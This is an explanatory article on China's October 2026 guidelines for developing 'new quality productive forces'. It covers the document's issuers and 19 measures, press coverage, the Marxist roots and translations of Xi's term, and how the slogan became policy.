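# "New quality productive forces" and China's October 2026 technology guidelines

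## What did China issue in October 2026?

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly published "Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces", a policy document that English-language media call "guidelines". Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in 2023 for productive capacity that comes from innovation rather than from more labour and capital. The two bodies tell ministries and provinces to strengthen research, master technologies that foreign suppliers could withhold, modernise old industries while building new ones, and spread artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy. They also forbid officials to use the slogan to justify wasteful projects.

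The CPC Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) is only a few thousand characters long in Chinese. Fu Yifu, writing in China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026), called it the first systematic policy document since the concept appeared. That is true in a narrow sense, because the State Council had already told the national legislature in June 2025 that it and the Central Committee had made "systematic arrangements" for the same goal, according to a translation in NPC Observer's *Report on the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*. The October guidelines gather such arrangements into one text under the names of the country's two highest policy-making bodies.

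### Who issued it, and with what force

The Central Committee has some 200 full members, whom a Party congress elects every five years. Between its meetings, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, a much smaller group around Xi, act for it. The State Council, made up of the premier, the vice-premiers and the heads of the ministries, runs the government. The Party ranks above the government, so the Central Committee sets the direction and the State Council turns it into plans, budgets and regulations.

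China's five-year plans, which set national economic and social goals, show how this works in practice. In January 2025 the Politburo set up a group to draft the Party's proposal for the current plan, the fifteenth, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xi headed the group and Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, was one of four deputies, as Xi said in a speech included in the Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2026), a study reader for officials. The CCP Central Committee issued the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that October. Li's cabinet, the State Council, then expanded it into a detailed outline "in accordance with" the Party's recommendations and submitted the outline to the National People's Congress, the legislature, in March 2026, according to the State Council's *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period*.

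The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning ministry, does most of that detailed work. It reports to the legislature every year on how the government has carried out the annual plan. In its latest report, the NDRC (2026) describes its work as following the decisions of the Central Committee and the State Council.

"Opinions" (*yijian*) are a routine format for Chinese policy documents. In April 2026, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued Opinions on saving energy and cutting carbon, and an NDRC official explained them to the press, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The October Opinions followed the same routine but ranked higher, because the two bodies issued them in their own names rather than through their general offices.

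Despite their mild name, Opinions are policy direction that ministries and provinces must carry out. The NDRC official who took questions on 9 October called this a "major political task" for all of them, in Xinhua's *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026). Opinions are not a statute, however, and many of the measures will have little effect until a ministry writes the rule. For example, the guidelines provide for a higher extra tax deduction for companies' research spending but give no rate. Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, reported this as a benefit for small and medium-sized technology firms. The Chinese sentence mentions such firms just before the deduction, but one can equally read it as covering companies in general. The difference could be worth a great deal of money, and only a later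 tax rule will settle which reading applies.

### What the text contains

The guidelines have a preamble of general requirements, five areas of work with 19 numbered measures, and a closing part on implementation.

| Part | Measures | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | – | Principles, relationships to balance, the main mark of success |
| Science and technology | 1–5 | Original research; core technologies; national laboratories and research universities; companies as innovators; bringing results to market |
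| Joining technology and industry | 6–10 | Traditional industries; emerging industries; future industries; the digital economy; the "AI Plus" programme |
| Ways of developing | 11–13 | A low-carbon, circular economy; green policy tools; energy |
| Institutions | 14–17 | Linking research to the economy; market regulation; finance; drawing on foreign capital, technology and partners |
| Talent | 18–19 | Training people; using them well and letting them change jobs |
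| Implementation | – | Duties of regions and ministries, prohibitions, coordination |

The text begins with four principles: innovation first, reform as the key, local conditions, and building the new before removing the old. The NDRC official gave each a fairly definite meaning in a longer version of the interview, Beijing News' *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026).

On this account, innovation covers management and institutions as well as technology and business models. Reform means removing rules that keep money, people and data from reaching the firms that could use them best. Respect for local conditions means that provinces should not all follow one model or build the same plants, because they differ in natural resources, industrial base and research capacity. The last principle, new-before-old, is that officials should phase out old sources of growth only after new ones are stable,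 because doing it sooner could leave a gap in output and put people out of work. In a state television report that Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* reproduced, Lin Xiaofeng of the NDRC's innovation centre called innovation the driving force, reform the guarantee, local conditions the method, and new-before-old the rhythm.

The preamble also lists relationships that officials must keep in balance: government and market, reform and development, self-reliance and openness, and development and security. Another pair, harder to translate, sets the quality of productive forces (*zhitai*) against the industries in which they appear (*yetai*). The NDRC official took this to mean that nobody should equate new quality productive forces with particular industries. On that reading, a steelworks that modernises can count, but making robots is not enough for a factory to qualify. The official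 was blunter about government and market, saying that governments should repair market failures, keep competition orderly, and stop luring investors with ruinous incentives and copying fashionable projects.

The Central Committee and the State Council assigned coordination to one Party body, the Office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, and one government body, the NDRC. The Office serves the Party commission in charge of economic policy. Together they handle theoretical research, strategic planning, coordination across regions and ministries, and the monitoring and evaluation of results. They refer major matters to the Central Committee and the State Council. Provinces can still choose their own approach, but under the Party centre's "unified leadership" and with the whole country treated as a single chessboard, a stock phrase for putting the national plan ahead of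 local interest.

### Why it came out now

Xi had been speaking about new quality productive forces for three years, so the interviewer first asked why the leadership had waited until October 2026. The NDRC official gave three reasons.

One aim of the document was to turn Xi's statements into a guide for action. Huang Qunhui, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the document in much the same way on state television, in CCTV's *焦点访谈｜如何点燃创新引擎 以新质生产力擘画高质量发展新蓝图* (2026).

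Another was to steer the 2026–2030 plan, whose theme is "high-quality development". The Party has used this term since 2017 for growth that it judges by efficiency, innovation and sustainability rather than by speed. The plan, for example, contains no growth figure for the five years as a whole; the government is to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and propose a number each year, which for 2026 was 4.5 to 5 per cent, as Huanqiu's *第一观察|习近平总书记为发展新质生产力作出新指引* (2026) reported. New quality productive forces are supposed to supply growth of this kind. Of the plan's 109 major projects, 28 serve that goal, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

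The remaining reason was to correct faults in practice. Some officials had taken the slogan to mean only emerging and future industries, and had neglected traditional ones. Some had pursued development and put off reform. Others had drawn up plans for the same few fashionable industries as their neighbours.

These faults probably explain the timing better than the other two reasons do. Xi's main statements were already public, and the plan had gone to the legislature seven months earlier, so either would have justified such a document in March. The official also presented the four principles as a correction of these faults, naming blind investment, rushes into new industries and neglect of old ones. The admission deserves some weight because a ministry has little to gain from inventing failures in a campaign associated with Xi, even though an NDRC spokesperson is not a neutral source on the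 NDRC's own policy.

### What it leaves out

The guidelines contain no productivity target, budget or deadlines. The CPC Central Committee and State Council name a "substantial" rise in total factor productivity (the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain) as the core mark of success, but they give no rate, starting year or end date for it. They ask officials to make full use of existing fiscal policies for future industries and to attract private capital, without putting a sum on either. The only physical quantity in the document is in the name of a farm programme already under way, which is meant to add 100 billion *jin* (50 million tonnes) of grain capacity.

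The two coordinating offices have orders to monitor and evaluate, but the guidelines contain no published standard for deciding whether a province has passed or failed. A reasonable defence of this format is that numbers belong in the five-year plan, for which the State Council specified 20 main indicators, and that the plan's end in 2030 is a sufficient deadline.

### How the press reported it

News summaries gave two quite different impressions of the document. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) opened with tighter oversight, investment bubbles and the demand that AI stay "safe, reliable and controllable". It placed the guidelines in the context of China's rivalry with the United States, although the Chinese text never names the United States. It also shortened Xi's phrase to "new productive forces". Xinhua's English reports opened with innovation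 and high-quality development. The first, which China Daily ran as *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), mentioned neither bubbles nor AI risk. A longer Xinhua report after midnight included the sentence on AI safety and a line against "involution-style" competition, in which firms or regions spend ever more for no overall gain. It still left out the warnings about bubbles and blind investment, and the threat to hold officials to account for heavy losses.

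Chinese readers did get those warnings. Xinhua's *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), a short summary that appeared within minutes of the full text, devoted most of its closing paragraph to them. Not every state outlet omitted them in English, since Tao and Ma reported both the prohibitions and the penalties.

The Chinese text contains all the points that Reuters and Xinhua led with, though Reuters compressed some of them. Reuters linked the development of "landmark products" to the "new nationwide system", the state-led pooling of laboratories, firms and money behind chosen technologies. In the Chinese text, landmark products are a focus of major research projects under measure 1, but the nationwide system comes under measure 2, on core technologies.

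Judged by length, Xinhua's English reports are closer to the original, because nearly all of the 19 measures are about building something. The warnings about bubbles come in the closing part, and AI risk gets one sentence at the end of measure 10 and a few words on governance in measure 15. Reuters better conveys the document's purpose. The NDRC official said that the four principles, which govern all 19 measures, exist to keep the campaign from going astray, rushing ahead or turning into a bubble.

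## What are "new quality productive forces"?

Officials need to know what counts as a new quality productive force to carry out the campaign as intended. Xi defined the term in January 2024, and the October guidelines repeat most of his definition. The definition is hard to follow without some knowledge of Marx, because "productive forces" is a Marxist term and Xi based the definition on Marx's concepts.

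### Marx's productive forces

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), divided all work into three elements: the work itself, the thing worked on, and the instruments. For a spinner, these are the spinning, the flax and the spindle. Chinese Marxists speak of labourers, objects of labour and means of labour. Objects of labour include what nature supplies, such as fish or unmined ore, and raw materials that earlier work has changed. Means of labour are mainly tools and machines, though Marx also counted workshops, canals and roads.

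Productive forces are, roughly, these elements taken together as a society's capacity to produce. Marx never defined the term more precisely. Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, pointed out that Marx's best-known summary of the theory doesn't define it, and Zhang and Fu, in *Triple Perspectives on Marx and Engels' Concept of Productive Forces*, accept that the two men's usage shifted. Xi uses all three elements, whereas Stalin's version covered tools and skilled people but left out materials, according to a history of the idea by Xia, Yue and Cheng (2024), *新质生产力的思想创新脉络*.

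The other half of the theory concerns relations of production, meaning the ownership, institutions and rules under which people produce. Marx argued in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) that these relations at first suit the productive forces and help them grow, but become "fetters" once the forces outgrow them. Guild rules, for example, suited small workshops but later hindered larger manufacture. Marx expected such a conflict to end in social revolution.

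The Party keeps the theory but changes its conclusion. Xi (2024), in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, said that relations of production "must be in keeping with" the productive forces, but in his account the Party brings this about through reform. The reforms in the October guidelines are fairly concrete, and none of them affects the Party's own position. They cover who owns data, what rights scientists have in inventions they make at work, how universities pay researchers, and whether a private company may lead a national research project.

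In a policy paper on the concept, Shaun Breslin and Ren Xinyuan find the choice of vocabulary a bit surprising, because for Marx new productive forces upset the existing social order, whereas the Party wants economic change to strengthen it. Xia, Yue and Cheng in effect answer this point. They grant that productive forces determine relations of production in the long run, but argue that old institutions can keep a new technology from reaching industry, so a government that reforms them first can bring new productive forces into being. This gives reform a much more active role than Marx gave it. He held that new relations of production never replace old ones until the material conditions for them have matured.

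### How Deng made room for science

Science is not one of the three elements, and it had no secure place in Party doctrine until Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the late 1970s, gave it one. In *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*, Deng (1978) noted that Marx had already counted science among the productive forces. He argued that two of the elements, tools and the workers who use them, depend on science, because tools and workers' skills always embody the science of their age. Better science therefore improves both, and the same number of workers can produce many times more.

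Deng needed this argument for political reasons. The Gang of Four, the radical leaders of the Cultural Revolution, had treated scientists and other intellectuals as class enemies. If science is a productive force, scientists are workers, and the Party has no grounds for persecuting them.

Ten years later Deng told the Czechoslovak president, Gustáv Husák, that Marx's statement was "incomplete" (*Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force*, Deng, 1988). Deng called science and technology a *primary* productive force (in Chinese, literally the "first") and concluded that China should spend more on research and education and pay its scientists better. Jiang Zemin, then the Party's general secretary, repeated the formula in his report to the 1992 Party congress (*Full Text of Jiang Zemin's Report at 14th Party Congress*, Beijing Review, 2011). Jiang later spoke of "advanced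 productive forces" and called science and technology their main mark, as Xia, Yue and Cheng recount. Xi ends his definition with the same term, saying that new quality productive forces "are in essence advanced productive forces".

### Xi's definition, part by part

Xi described new quality productive forces as led by innovation and as a departure from the traditional path of growth. *China in Transition*, a column from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, explains that a country's productive forces can grow because it has more inputs, such as labour and equipment, or because those inputs get better. Xi's term refers to the second kind of growth, as when a farm buys a better tractor rather than a second one.

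Xi then named three causes: revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, "innovative allocation of production factors", and the deep upgrading of industries, including old ones. The second means getting money, skilled people and data to whoever can make the most of them, which requires no invention.

Xi listed the three without saying whether a project needs all of them, and the answer makes a large difference to what qualifies. Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing who is now an influential economic commentator, took a strict view in a January 2024 speech at Peking University. Brookings' *Unleashing "new quality productive forces"* reports that he said the technology has to be disruptive, so ordinary technical progress and marginal improvement do not qualify. The official view is now looser. The NDRC official who explained the October guidelines said that upgrading a traditional industry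 can also develop new quality productive forces.

Marx's three elements (labourers, means of labour and objects of labour) are all to improve, as is the way producers combine them. Xia, Yue and Cheng take this to mean better-educated workers, more technology in the tools, and a wider range of things to work on. They also add inputs that Marx did not list, especially data.

Finally, Xi made a large rise in total factor productivity (TFP) the "core mark" of new quality productive forces. TFP comes from mainstream economics, and Brookings calls its use here an important nod to that field. Marx's elements describe what is supposed to change in a factory or on a farm, while TFP growth offers a way, at least in principle, to judge whether the change was worth its cost, because it excludes growth in output that comes from adding labour or capital.

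The guidelines, which Xinhua published in full, keep the causes, the elements and the core mark from Xi's description. Xi said that breakthroughs, reallocation and upgrading give rise to new quality productive forces, and the guidelines now require officials to "promote" all three.

### The Chinese wording and its translations

The Chinese phrase is 新质生产力 (*xin zhi shengchanli*). *Xin* means "new", *shengchanli* means "productive forces", and *zhi*, which is difficult to translate, is rendered as "quality". The first two characters belong together, so "productive forces of a new quality" would be a fuller translation. The standard one, "new quality productive forces", can easily sound like praise for something both new and good.

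*Zhi* can mean how good a thing is as well as what kind of thing it is. Xia, Yue and Cheng use the first sense, describing a leap in how good the productive forces are. Liang Haoguang and Huang Wei's *Technological Innovation Spurring New Quality Productive Forces and Its Global Effect* (2025) instead describes a transformation "from quantitative to qualitative change". This is the old Marxist idea that gradual change in amount eventually produces a change in kind, as when heated water becomes steam. China Daily's glossary entry *新质生产力 new quality productive forces* (2024) calls *zhi* the key to the phrase without specifying which sense is meant.

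English translations of the term varied at first. The English website of China's State Council used "new productive forces" in its report of Xi's speech. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used "new qualitative productive forces" in its bilingual edition, *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*. Breslin and Ren observe that an official English term for a new Chinese concept often takes time to emerge, and that the shorter version omits the word for quality. Without that word, the term sounds like a name for new industries, which is the misreading that the NDRC now wants to correct.

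Some Chinese scholars prefer the translation "new quality productivity", since *shengchanli* can also mean "productivity". Xia, Yue and Cheng reject it. They argue that productivity is about efficiency, which "quality" already covers, whereas productive forces are about capacity, including the capacity to turn science into industry. Marx and Engels also used "productive forces" in English. But the official translation of Xi's speech defines new quality productive forces as "productivity in an advanced form".

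More seriously, the official English translation obscures the only test in the definition. In Chinese, Xi singles out TFP growth as the core mark of new quality productive forces, which CSIS translates as the "core sign". The official English makes raising TFP just one of the things these forces are meant to do, alongside upgrading labourers and tools. The Beijing Municipal Government's (2024) translation keeps the test ("as represented by a substantial increase") but mistranslates "objects of labour" as "objectives of labor".

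### Quality and industry

The Chinese text of Xi's January 2024 definition already contained the word *zhitai* (质态), roughly the quality or condition of productive forces. The English versions mostly omit it. The October guidelines newly pair it with *yetai* (业态), an everyday business word for a type of trade, such as supermarkets or online shops.

In the longer interview that Beijing News published, the NDRC official defined *zhitai* as the inner character of productive forces and *yetai* as the outward form that carries them. The two affect each other, because new technology can create an industry, but technology produces nothing until a business uses it. The official therefore wanted every industry to aim for quality and no industry to be pushed ahead on its own.

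Marx drew a similar distinction in *Capital*, where he wrote that what distinguishes economic epochs is "not the articles made, but how they are made". By this test, a country that makes a new product with old methods has not entered a new epoch.

Chinese officials had some excuse for equating the term with certain industries. In his first uses of the phrase, Xi tied it to emerging and future industries, and Brookings took an official list of future industries from January 2024, which included humanoid robots and nuclear fusion, to be the implied targets. Xi did say in March 2024, according to Xinhua, that developing new quality productive forces did not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. But the October guidelines still name favoured industries, and checking a project against a list is much quicker than finding out whether it has raised productivity, which takes years.

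### Four cases

Some invented cases show where the definition is firm and where it gives way.

Suppose a steel mill installs an AI system that adjusts its furnaces to burn less fuel per tonne. Steelmaking is an old industry, but the guidelines list metallurgy among the industries to upgrade with digital and green technology, and Xi called new quality productive forces "green in nature". The system raises productivity as long as the software, sensors and engineers cost less than the fuel they save. The upgrade qualifies under the NDRC's reading but probably not under Huang Qifan's, because a lower fuel bill is a marginal improvement.

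Suppose a province builds an electric-car plant that the country does not need. The plant would count as a new quality productive force if judged by its industry, because the guidelines list electric cars among the emerging industries, and it may be full of robots. But if Chinese factories can already make more cars than people will buy, the new plant adds workers and capital without adding much output, and national TFP falls. The NDRC official condemned this kind of copycat building as an enormous waste of resources.

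A plant may look excellent in its own accounts while leaving a factory two provinces away idle. If the plant drives out worse producers, it may even raise productivity in the end. Xi did not say whether the core mark refers to the total factor productivity of a firm, a province or the country. Only the national figure would show that a plant is redundant, and no provincial governor is responsible for that figure.

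An app that makes a large profit by drawing advertising away from a rival, but lowers nobody's costs, does not qualify, however digital and inventive it is, because profit is not part of the definition. To qualify, an app has to make other people's work cheaper or better. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, defends online platforms because they have helped to cut logistics costs, which sometimes took 30 to 40 per cent of sales revenue seven or eight years earlier. A company's accounts will not always show whether its app has such benefits, because income from a strong market position looks much like income from efficiency.

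A fusion laboratory with no product is the opposite of the steel mill, because it works in a favoured field but has no output yet. It uses scientists and equipment, so any effect it has on TFP for now is negative. Xi spoke of turning research results into "actual productive forces", and the NDRC official quoted him as saying that innovation is not complete with a paper or a patent. Strictly, then, the laboratory is a bet on a future productive force. Deng defended such bets in 1978, saying that major theoretical breakthroughs lead "sooner or later" to enormous progress in production. That is a decent reason to fund fusion research, but it applies equally to a laboratory that is making no progress.

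### Does the term exclude anything?

The guidelines cover indoor farming, mining, textiles, steel and quantum technology. A sceptic can fairly object that a term that covers all of these excludes nothing, so every official and company will claim to be developing new quality productive forces. At the beginning of 2024, China's two best-known liquor makers, Moutai and Wuliangye, rushed to declare that they too were new quality productive forces, according to *Yao Yang says "new quality productive forces" means improving total factor productivity* in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

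Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, explains how this happens in a passage that the newsletter Pekingnology quotes from *Slogan Politics*, a book on China's foreign-policy concepts. Zeng writes that the leadership tends to launch a phrase first and let scholars and officials fill in the meaning afterwards. Because the phrase is vague, they can give it whatever meaning they prefer, and they try harder when money is at stake. Pekingnology suggests that the account fits domestic slogans too, and the example of the liquor makers supports this.

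Breslin and Ren, sceptical for other reasons, call the concept a grand vision "short on details" and find its main objective not particularly new. They see it largely as an update of Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan for upgrading manufacturing, and "dual circulation", a 2020 strategy for relying more on the home market and less on imported technology. But they advise outsiders to take the phrase seriously as a statement of where China's leaders want to go, because to a Marxist, new productive forces mean a change in the nature of the economy.

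In a May 2024 article for the Beijing Daily, translated by Pekingnology, Yao gives the best reply to the charge that the term is empty. Yao argues that developing new quality productive forces simply means raising TFP, so it would be a mistake to sort industries into those that count and those that do not. One of Yao's examples is the online fashion company Shein. Clothing is a traditional industry, but Shein qualifies because its flexible production raises productivity.

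If Yao is right, the breadth of the term is not a defect. "Efficient" can also describe a firm in any industry, yet many firms are not efficient. Xi's term excludes growth that comes only from adding labour and capital, and China has had a lot of that. Before 2010, Yao writes, growth came mainly from high saving and from the move of 200 to 300 million workers from the countryside to the cities. In 2024 Yao put China's potential growth for the coming years at about 5.5 per cent a year, of which capital accumulation would still supply about 3.6 points. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of China's growth would fall outside the concept.

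The term can also be defended without a precise definition, because even a vague slogan can show officials what their superiors want. Brookings sees the Marxist vocabulary this way, as a means of marking distance from the more market-minded consensus of the reform era, putting the Party at the centre and helping to keep attention on technology. This is probably true, but the defence is weaker than it seems. Officials who planned the same few industries as their neighbours had understood very well that their superiors wanted technology, but they had no reason to stop duplicating each other's plans.

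Yao's test would supply one, if officials could use it. It began as one economist's interpretation, and Pekingnology introduced the article with the hope that he was right. The October guidelines have since moved the official position close to his, by keeping TFP as the core criterion and not tying "new quality" to particular industries, so the term does have content. The sceptics are still right about how people will use it, because Xi set no threshold for a "substantial" rise in TFP, and the figure comes too late for most decisions. An official who has to approve or refuse a car plant this year cannot look up its future effect on national productivity, and will be tempted to fall back on the list of industries.

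## How did the phrase become policy?

Xi first used the phrase on provincial tours in 2023, in connection with emerging and future industries. He defined it in January 2024, several months after officials had a list of industries. The Party leadership wrote it into a reform programme in July 2024 and carried it into the national five-year plan in March 2026. By October 2026, much of the guidelines' content had already been through one or more of these stages.

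### From a tour to a definition

Most accounts date the phrase to September 2023, when Xi visited Heilongjiang, a northeastern province of old heavy industry. In an interview published by Beijing News, the NDRC official who explained the guidelines dated Xi's statements from July of that year. That date comes from Xi, who told the Politburo in January 2024 that he had been raising the idea since July 2023 in Sichuan, Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Guangxi. This remark appears in extracts from his speeches that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in November 2025, according to 中国信息报 (2025), the newspaper of China's statistics bureau. But the earliest extract is from Heilongjiang on 8 September 2023. Probably Xi worked out the idea on tours that began in July, and the Party chose to preserve his wording only from September.

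In Heilongjiang, Xi began with the province's existing industries and called for faster upgrading of traditional manufacturing. He then turned to emerging and future industries and applied the new phrase to them, according to Xinhua's text of the extracts. An official who remembered only that sentence would have taken it as a list of new industries to develop.

In December 2023 Xi turned what had been advice to a few provinces into a national task by using the phrase at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where the leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year. He now said that new quality productive forces come from "disruptive" and frontier technologies that give rise to new industries. He also spoke of *developing* these forces, where on tour he had spoken of *forming* them.

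Xi then defined the phrase on 31 January 2024, at a Politburo "collective study session". An outside expert usually lectures the leaders at these sessions, and CSIS describes them as important signals of the leadership's priorities. Xi said he wanted a new concept because high-quality development needed a theory of productive forces to guide it, and practice had run ahead of theory. Parts of the speech appear almost unchanged in the October 2026 guidelines. For example, the measure on the low-carbon economy repeats Xi's words on green manufacturing, green services and green energy.

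On 5 March 2024 the government's annual work report put new quality productive forces first among its ten tasks for the year. On the same day Xi warned legislators from Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, against rushing in, creating bubbles and following a single model. He told them to choose new industries selectively, according to local resources, existing industry and research capacity. Two of the four principles in the guidelines, local conditions and new-before-old, appear in that speech. Officials therefore had the warning from the start of the campaign.

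Xi was more direct in May 2024, at a meeting with business people and economists. He said that the meaning of the term was open to further discussion, asked whether it meant only emerging industries, and answered that upgrading a traditional industry counted too. He said officials should not fixate on the "new three" (electric cars, batteries and solar panels), or all rush in and then all pull out. In October 2026, the NDRC was still correcting the misreading that the term covered only emerging industries.

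### From speeches to decisions

A speech by Xi carries great weight, but ministries also need a decision that assigns them work. The first such decision came on 18 July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, adopted the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). The resolution contains more than 300 reform measures, and one section concerns the institutions that new quality productive forces need.

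That section begins with most of the January definition and then turns to rules and money. Xi highlighted four items for the plenum: rules for new fields, a mechanism to increase funding for future industries, national standards that push old industries to modernise, and a better flow of advanced inputs. Elsewhere in the resolution, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2024), the Central Committee backed capable private companies to lead major national technology projects and called for arrangements to get state-owned companies to do original research. The October 2026 guidelines repeat both sentences word for word. The Central Committee also gave itself until 2029 to complete the resolution's reforms. That deadline covers the measures repeated in the guidelines, although the guidelines do not mention it.

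In April 2025 Xi told provincial leaders that new quality productive forces must have a "more prominent strategic position" in the coming five-year plan. The Central Committee adopted its proposal for the plan on 23 October 2025. The official English version, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), includes the phrase under a core principle, high-quality development, and lists "major breakthroughs" in developing the forces among the objectives for 2030.

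The 2025 meeting's main addition was a link to self-reliance, China's aim of making critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Liu (2025) reports in *How Tech Self-Reliance Shapes China's New Five-Year Plan*, an analysis for the business magazine Caixin, that the communiqué put technological self-reliance first, to "spearhead" the new productive forces. Zhou Chengxiong, an innovation researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Liu that the government had moved from supporting single inventions to improving the whole innovation system, because countries now compete at the level of systems.

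This is slightly at odds with Xi's definition. If a factory replaces an imported machine with a domestic one that costs more and breaks down more often, the country becomes more self-reliant but, for now, less productive. The switch may still be worthwhile if the foreign supplier is likely to cut China off, or if the domestic machine improves with use. But that is a judgement about security or the distant future, and it can't be made from total factor productivity (TFP), the core mark of the concept. The goal in the 2025 recommendations is "steady gains" in TFP, which is more modest than the "substantial" rise in the definition and the guidelines.

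The government's plan went to the legislature in March 2026. The third of its 18 parts has the phrase in its title, right after self-reliance in science and technology, according to the contents list in Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The chapters in that part cover core technologies, the innovation system, companies as innovators, and education and talent. Factories, services and infrastructure are in the second part, whose title does not include the phrase. In another English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the third part's title calls self-reliance a "forerunner" of new quality productive forces. In both translations, the planners grouped the concept with science and skills, which helped somewhat to counter the habit of equating it with certain industries.

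During the same session, Xi spoke to the Jiangsu delegation on the subject for the third year in a row. Xinhua reported that he wanted results in removing the institutional obstacles to new quality productive forces, as well as breakthroughs in research and industry. By then the phrase had a definition, a reform programme and a place in the plan, but no single document set out how ministries and provinces should put it into practice.

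### Why a slogan carries weight

Officials usually first encounter a new phrase from the general secretary as study material. In February 2024, within a month of the Politburo session, the Party propaganda department at Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a booklet for the university's Party study groups, number 106 in a series, with Xinhua's report on the session. Other universities compiled their own readers, with articles on how higher education could support new quality productive forces. These materials don't change what laboratories do, but everyone who applies for funding can learn from them which words their superiors are now using.

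Ministries then applied the phrase to work they were already doing. China Daily's *China's high-quality development creates opportunities for int'l businesses* (2024) reports that Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, told a forum of business leaders in Beijing in March 2024 that China would speed up the development of new quality productive forces. The steps he listed were upgrading traditional industries, fostering emerging ones and using technology to drive both, all of which the NDRC had been doing for years.

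The State Council's June 2025 report to the legislature shows how broadly officials can apply the phrase. In NPC Observer's translation, the report lists a deep-sea drilling ship, the C919 passenger jet and 15.2 trillion yuan of outstanding loans to high-tech companies among the achievements of new quality productive forces. The C919 first flew in 2017, six years before Xi coined the phrase. Its success therefore cannot be a result of the campaign, though it may well be an example of what Xi meant.

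Newspapers do the same for companies. Xinhua's *China's new quality productive forces gather steam to turbocharge future growth* (2025) features Ansteel, a steelmaker in the northeast that cut production costs by 15 per cent with a system for handling molten steel, and a Guangdong mould maker that shortened its production cycle by about 30 per cent. Savings like these come much closer to meeting Xi's test than a new factory does. Still, the mould maker dates from 2016 and automated early, so here too the label was applied to earlier work.

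Xi complained about this habit in the speech that defined the new phrase. According to Xinhua's text, he said some officials claimed to promote high-quality development, the previous slogan, while pouring "old wine in new bottles". The same January session called for a better system of assessing officials on high-quality development. New quality productive forces were now supposed to be the way to achieve it, so ambitious officials had good reason to show that they were developing them.

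For banks, the phrase mainly signals which borrowers the state wants funded. The guidelines go further and encourage banks to design loans suited to the "characteristics" of new quality productive forces, according to Xinhua's full text. Loan officers, like government officials, cannot know a borrower's future effect on national productivity, so unless regulators supply better criteria, this provision could indirectly bring back the list of industries.

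The best-documented example of what happens next comes from the provinces. Under the slogan, some regions rushed into projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Blazing a high-quality development path suited to local conditions* (2026). At a conference on cities in the summer of 2025, Xi asked, "Does it make sense for every single province to develop these same industries?" He had warned against this sixteen months earlier, in March 2024. Output per person differs up to fourfold between China's provinces, so a project that is sensible in one can be hopeless in another. The episode suggests that a slogan is effective at getting provinces to act, but much less effective at getting them to pursue different industries.

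### What the guidelines repeat and what they add

The comparison below covers eight passages from the guidelines. The first four are concrete promises about research and finance that readers could easily assume are new. The other four concern how the state runs the campaign.

| Passage in the October 2026 guidelines | Earlier text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve funds for company research (measure 4) | 2024 resolution, same words | Repeats |
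| Higher extra tax deduction for research (measure 4) | 2024 resolution, in a sentence on small and medium-sized technology firms | Sharpens: now "companies'" research spending |
| "Use first, pay later" licences for small firms (measure 5) | 2024 resolution; State Council report of June 2025 | Repeats |
| Patient capital, meaning money that can wait years for a return (measure 16) | 2024 resolution: "develop" it | Repeats, with "expand" for "develop" |
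| Research tasks built into major national projects (measure 14) | Earlier reforms, which mostly pushed finished research towards industry | Adds |
| The four relationships (preamble) | 2025 recommendations: government and market, as well as development and security | Adds the pairing of quality with industry |
| Punishment for heavy losses from blind investment (closing part) | Xi's warnings of 2024; a ban on unlawful local incentives in the 2024 resolution | Adds the penalty |
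| Two named coordinating offices (closing part) | The NDRC's report to the legislature for the State Council in June 2025 | Adds the Party office and the duty to evaluate |

All four research and finance promises are at least two years old. They may still be serious, since the 2029 deadline has not passed and Chinese leaders often repeat a measure to show that they still want it. But slow progress could also explain the repetition. In the June 2025 report, "use first, pay later" licensing is among the tasks still to come, and the State Council admitted that financial support for innovation was "insufficient". Treating these measures as new stimulus from October 2026 would count them twice.

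Of the promises in this group, only the tax deduction was reworded in a way that might matter. In 2024 the Central Committee promised to increase the deduction in a sentence about small and medium-sized technology firms, without saying whose research spending it meant. The new sentence opens the same way but adds the word for "companies" before "research spending", which slightly favours the reading that large companies benefit too.

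The measure on funding for future industries, for example, grew from one text to the next. In 2024 the Central Committee called for a mechanism to increase the funding. In 2025 it added risk sharing and a list of industries that includes quantum technology, biomanufacturing, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. The guidelines keep both the list and the mechanism. They also add a reference to *existing* fiscal policies, which in practice means ministries should not expect a new budget line.

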